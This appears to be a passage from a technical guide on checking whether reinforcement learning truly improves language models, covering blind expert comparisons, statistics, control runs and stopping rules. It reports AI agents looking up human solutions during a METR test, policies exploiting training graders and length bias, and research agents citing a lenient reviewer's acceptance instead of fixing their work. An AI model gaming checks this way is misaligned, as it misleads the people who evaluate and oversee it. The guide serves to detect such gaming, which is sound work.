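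### Blind comparisons by experts

A held-out model may share the training grader's weaknesses, so the developer should also ask subject experts to compare outputs. For each new prompt, an expert sees one output from the starting model and one from the trained model, unlabelled and in random order, and chooses the one they would rather use. Blinding matters because experts may favour the version they expect to be better, though they may still identify the trained model if it has a recognisable style.

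The experts also need enough time and the right tools. Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave their readers three minutes per question, which would be too short here. An expert comparing two research summaries should be able to open the sources, run the code and repeat the calculations. It helps to have a different person count factual errors, since graders who like an answer overall tend to see fewer faults in it.

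A model can win more comparisons by writing longer answers, even if they aren't better. Suppose the trained model wins 240 of 400 comparisons, or 60%. In 300 of them its answer is much longer, and it wins 195 of those, or 65%. In the other 100 the answers are about equally long, and it wins only 45. Its overall lead therefore comes from the comparisons where its answer is much longer. This doesn't prove that the extra length is padding, because some questions need a longer answer. The developer should collect more pairs of similar length and ask the experts whether the added material was useful.

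### How many comparisons are enough

If two models are equally good, the win rate over n independent comparisons varies around 50% with a standard error of √(0.25/n). Over 200 comparisons, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a 55% win rate is 1.4 standard errors from even. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 16% of the time. Over 400 comparisons, the standard error is 2.5 points, so the same win rate is 2 standard errors from even, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, a developer needs about 780 comparisons.

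Repeated prompts make the true uncertainty larger, because several verdicts on one prompt are partly the same evidence. If the trained model happens to know a lot about one medical question, it will probably win every comparison on that question. With m comparisons per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the standard error grows by a factor of

√( 1 + (m − 1)ρ )

Suppose the 400 comparisons use only 100 prompts, four times each, and results on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. The 400 comparisons then give about as much information as 210 independent ones. The standard error is 1.38 times as large, so a 55% win rate is only 1.45 standard errors above 50%.

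Shared graders have the same effect. If four experts each judge 100 pairs, an expert who likes the trained model's style can bias 100 verdicts. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts from the same expert makes the standard error 2.4 times as large, so a 55% win rate is only 0.8 standard errors from 50%. A developer with money for 400 comparisons should spread them over as many prompts and experts as possible, and calculate the uncertainty from the differences between prompts and between experts.

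### Control runs

Even when a model really improves, the reward may not be the cause. Random rewards alone can raise scores, so the developer should train a second copy of the model on them and keep everything else the same. If both copies improve equally, the model probably learned little from the real reward.

Two runs of the same training can also end differently by chance. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times by imitation, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and some initial values. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a spread of 7.7 points, which was larger than every difference they had been trying to attribute to better data or a different training recipe. They had tested each version on 1,000 questions, but more questions wouldn't have reduced this variation, because it came from the training.

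To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ between two training methods, when scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, a developer needs about

2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)²

runs of each method. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, a difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs per method, and one of 3.2 points about 40. They couldn't afford that many, and few developers of large models could. With one run of each kind, only a difference much larger than the usual variation is convincing.

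### Problems with answers the model can't have seen

The experts can judge a model's answers more reliably on problems that people have already solved, because they can compare them with the known solutions. As with forecasting questions, the model must not be able to remember the answers or look them up. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had to exclude some attempts from a test on open-source software because several AI agents had looked up the human solution on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

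Unpublished work avoids the problem. The developer can give the model a question that a research group has answered but not yet published, and ask the group to grade the result. For ordinary office work, a recent internal report could serve the same purpose if its contents aren't in the training data.

### Choosing the stopping rule beforehand

The choice of when to stop training can reverse a conclusion. Raychev and colleagues trained a reasoning judge and compared it with the same model before that training. After 460 steps, the policy that learned from the untrained judge had a rating of 542, and the policy that learned from the trained judge had a rating of 501. But the second policy had reached 803 earlier in the run. Someone who chose the stopping point after seeing these results could argue for either judge.

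A sensible rule might be to save the model every 50 steps, stop training after three checks without improvement on a held-out evaluator, and submit the best version for expert comparison. The number of expert comparisons should also be set in advance. If a developer checks the results after every 80 comparisons and stops once the difference is significant at the 5% level, the chance of finding a difference when none exists rises to about 14% over 400 comparisons.

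It also helps to write down before training how large a gain would count as success, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos did for their reinforcement learning run. Training made the model 9.1 points better at obeying a request to think in English, but they reported that this was less than the gain they had required.

### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would refuse

METR's studies of software show that code can pass good automatic tests and still fall far short of what an expert would accept. In *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff read 15 of the attempts and found none ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but the staff estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a human had needed for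 a whole task. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, and three had poor documentation.

The reviewers in that study knew that an AI had written the code, and they weren't the projects' own maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026) improved on both points by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by AI models without knowing who had written them. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency.

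After this adjustment, approval was still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The reported standard error is 2.7 points, but METR's calculation treated every change as independent, although only four people judged the changes and several models often attempted the same task. Even if the true standard error were three times as large, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance. The evidence for METR's other finding, that approval rose more slowly than test scores, is much weaker, at 1.7 standard errors.

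Many rejections were for poor code quality, which the tests didn't measure, but some of the changes failed to fix the original problem or broke other code. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their changes after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

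### Two research papers that their judges rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied expert review to a much fuzzier task. They gave the main question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days and a $3,000 budget for using the model. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as if for a leading conference, and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

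The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them within hours, and wrote papers about negative results. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work. By contrast, Claude agents had far outperformed two human researchers on the weak-to-strong training problem, where a program could score every attempt.

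Automated reviewers rated the papers more favorably than the experts did. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited the recommendation in their final reports. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but its usual verdict was only a "weak reject", and it listed the most serious faults among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. If a developer had used the lenient tool as a reward, training would have reinforced work that the experts rejected. The stricter reviewer may not be reliable either, since both papers were bad and it might reject good papers too.

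The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted this risk because blind reviewers often know less about the subject and have only a few hours. Two NeurIPS committees that reviewed the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The researchers also repeated one of the two tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same faults. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, but the verdicts were clear enough that a modest bias probably didn't change them.

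### What to change when a check fails

| Result of the check | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out evaluator sees no gain | The policy exploits the training grader | Use a stronger grader; simplify the criteria |
| Judges without the rubric prefer the old model | The rubric omits something important | Add the missing quality; make critical criteria compulsory |
| Experts who check facts find more errors | The reward favours plausible answers | Give the training graders sources and tools |
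| The gain disappears at equal length | The reward favours long answers | Collect comparisons in which the shorter answer is better |
| A random-reward run improves as much | The reward carries little information | Measure the grader's errors; choose prompts with mixed results |
| The gain disappears on unseen problems | The model had seen the test answers, or training was too narrow | Replace the test; vary the training prompts |
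| Quality peaks long before the end | Over-optimisation | Keep the earlier version; retrain the grader on new outputs |

Simpler criteria can help because graders often overlook part of a complicated one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of the undeserved credit in their runs went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. A developer could, for example, split "names the drug and explains the risk" into two criteria.

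Retraining the grader on the policy's latest outputs should delay over-optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final gold score.

### Errors that all the experts share

Neither measures of agreement nor any of these checks can reveal an error that every expert makes. Suppose the trained model's answer is truly better in 45% of comparisons, but the experts share a misconception that leads them to prefer it in 55%. After 10,000 independent comparisons, the result would wrongly favour the trained model by 10 standard errors. Hiding the source of each answer wouldn't help, and giving the experts more time would help only if it led one of them to question the misconception. A held-out judge model may have learned the same misconception from people's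 writing, and a random-reward control would show only that the real reward had changed the model's behaviour.

A developer could plant known errors in some outputs to see how often the experts catch them, but only errors that somebody already recognises. Solved problems have a similar limit. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors were the best available judges of their own questions, and the faults they found were basic. But if they had shared a misunderstanding of their subject with the rest of their field, they might also have rejected a paper that got it right.
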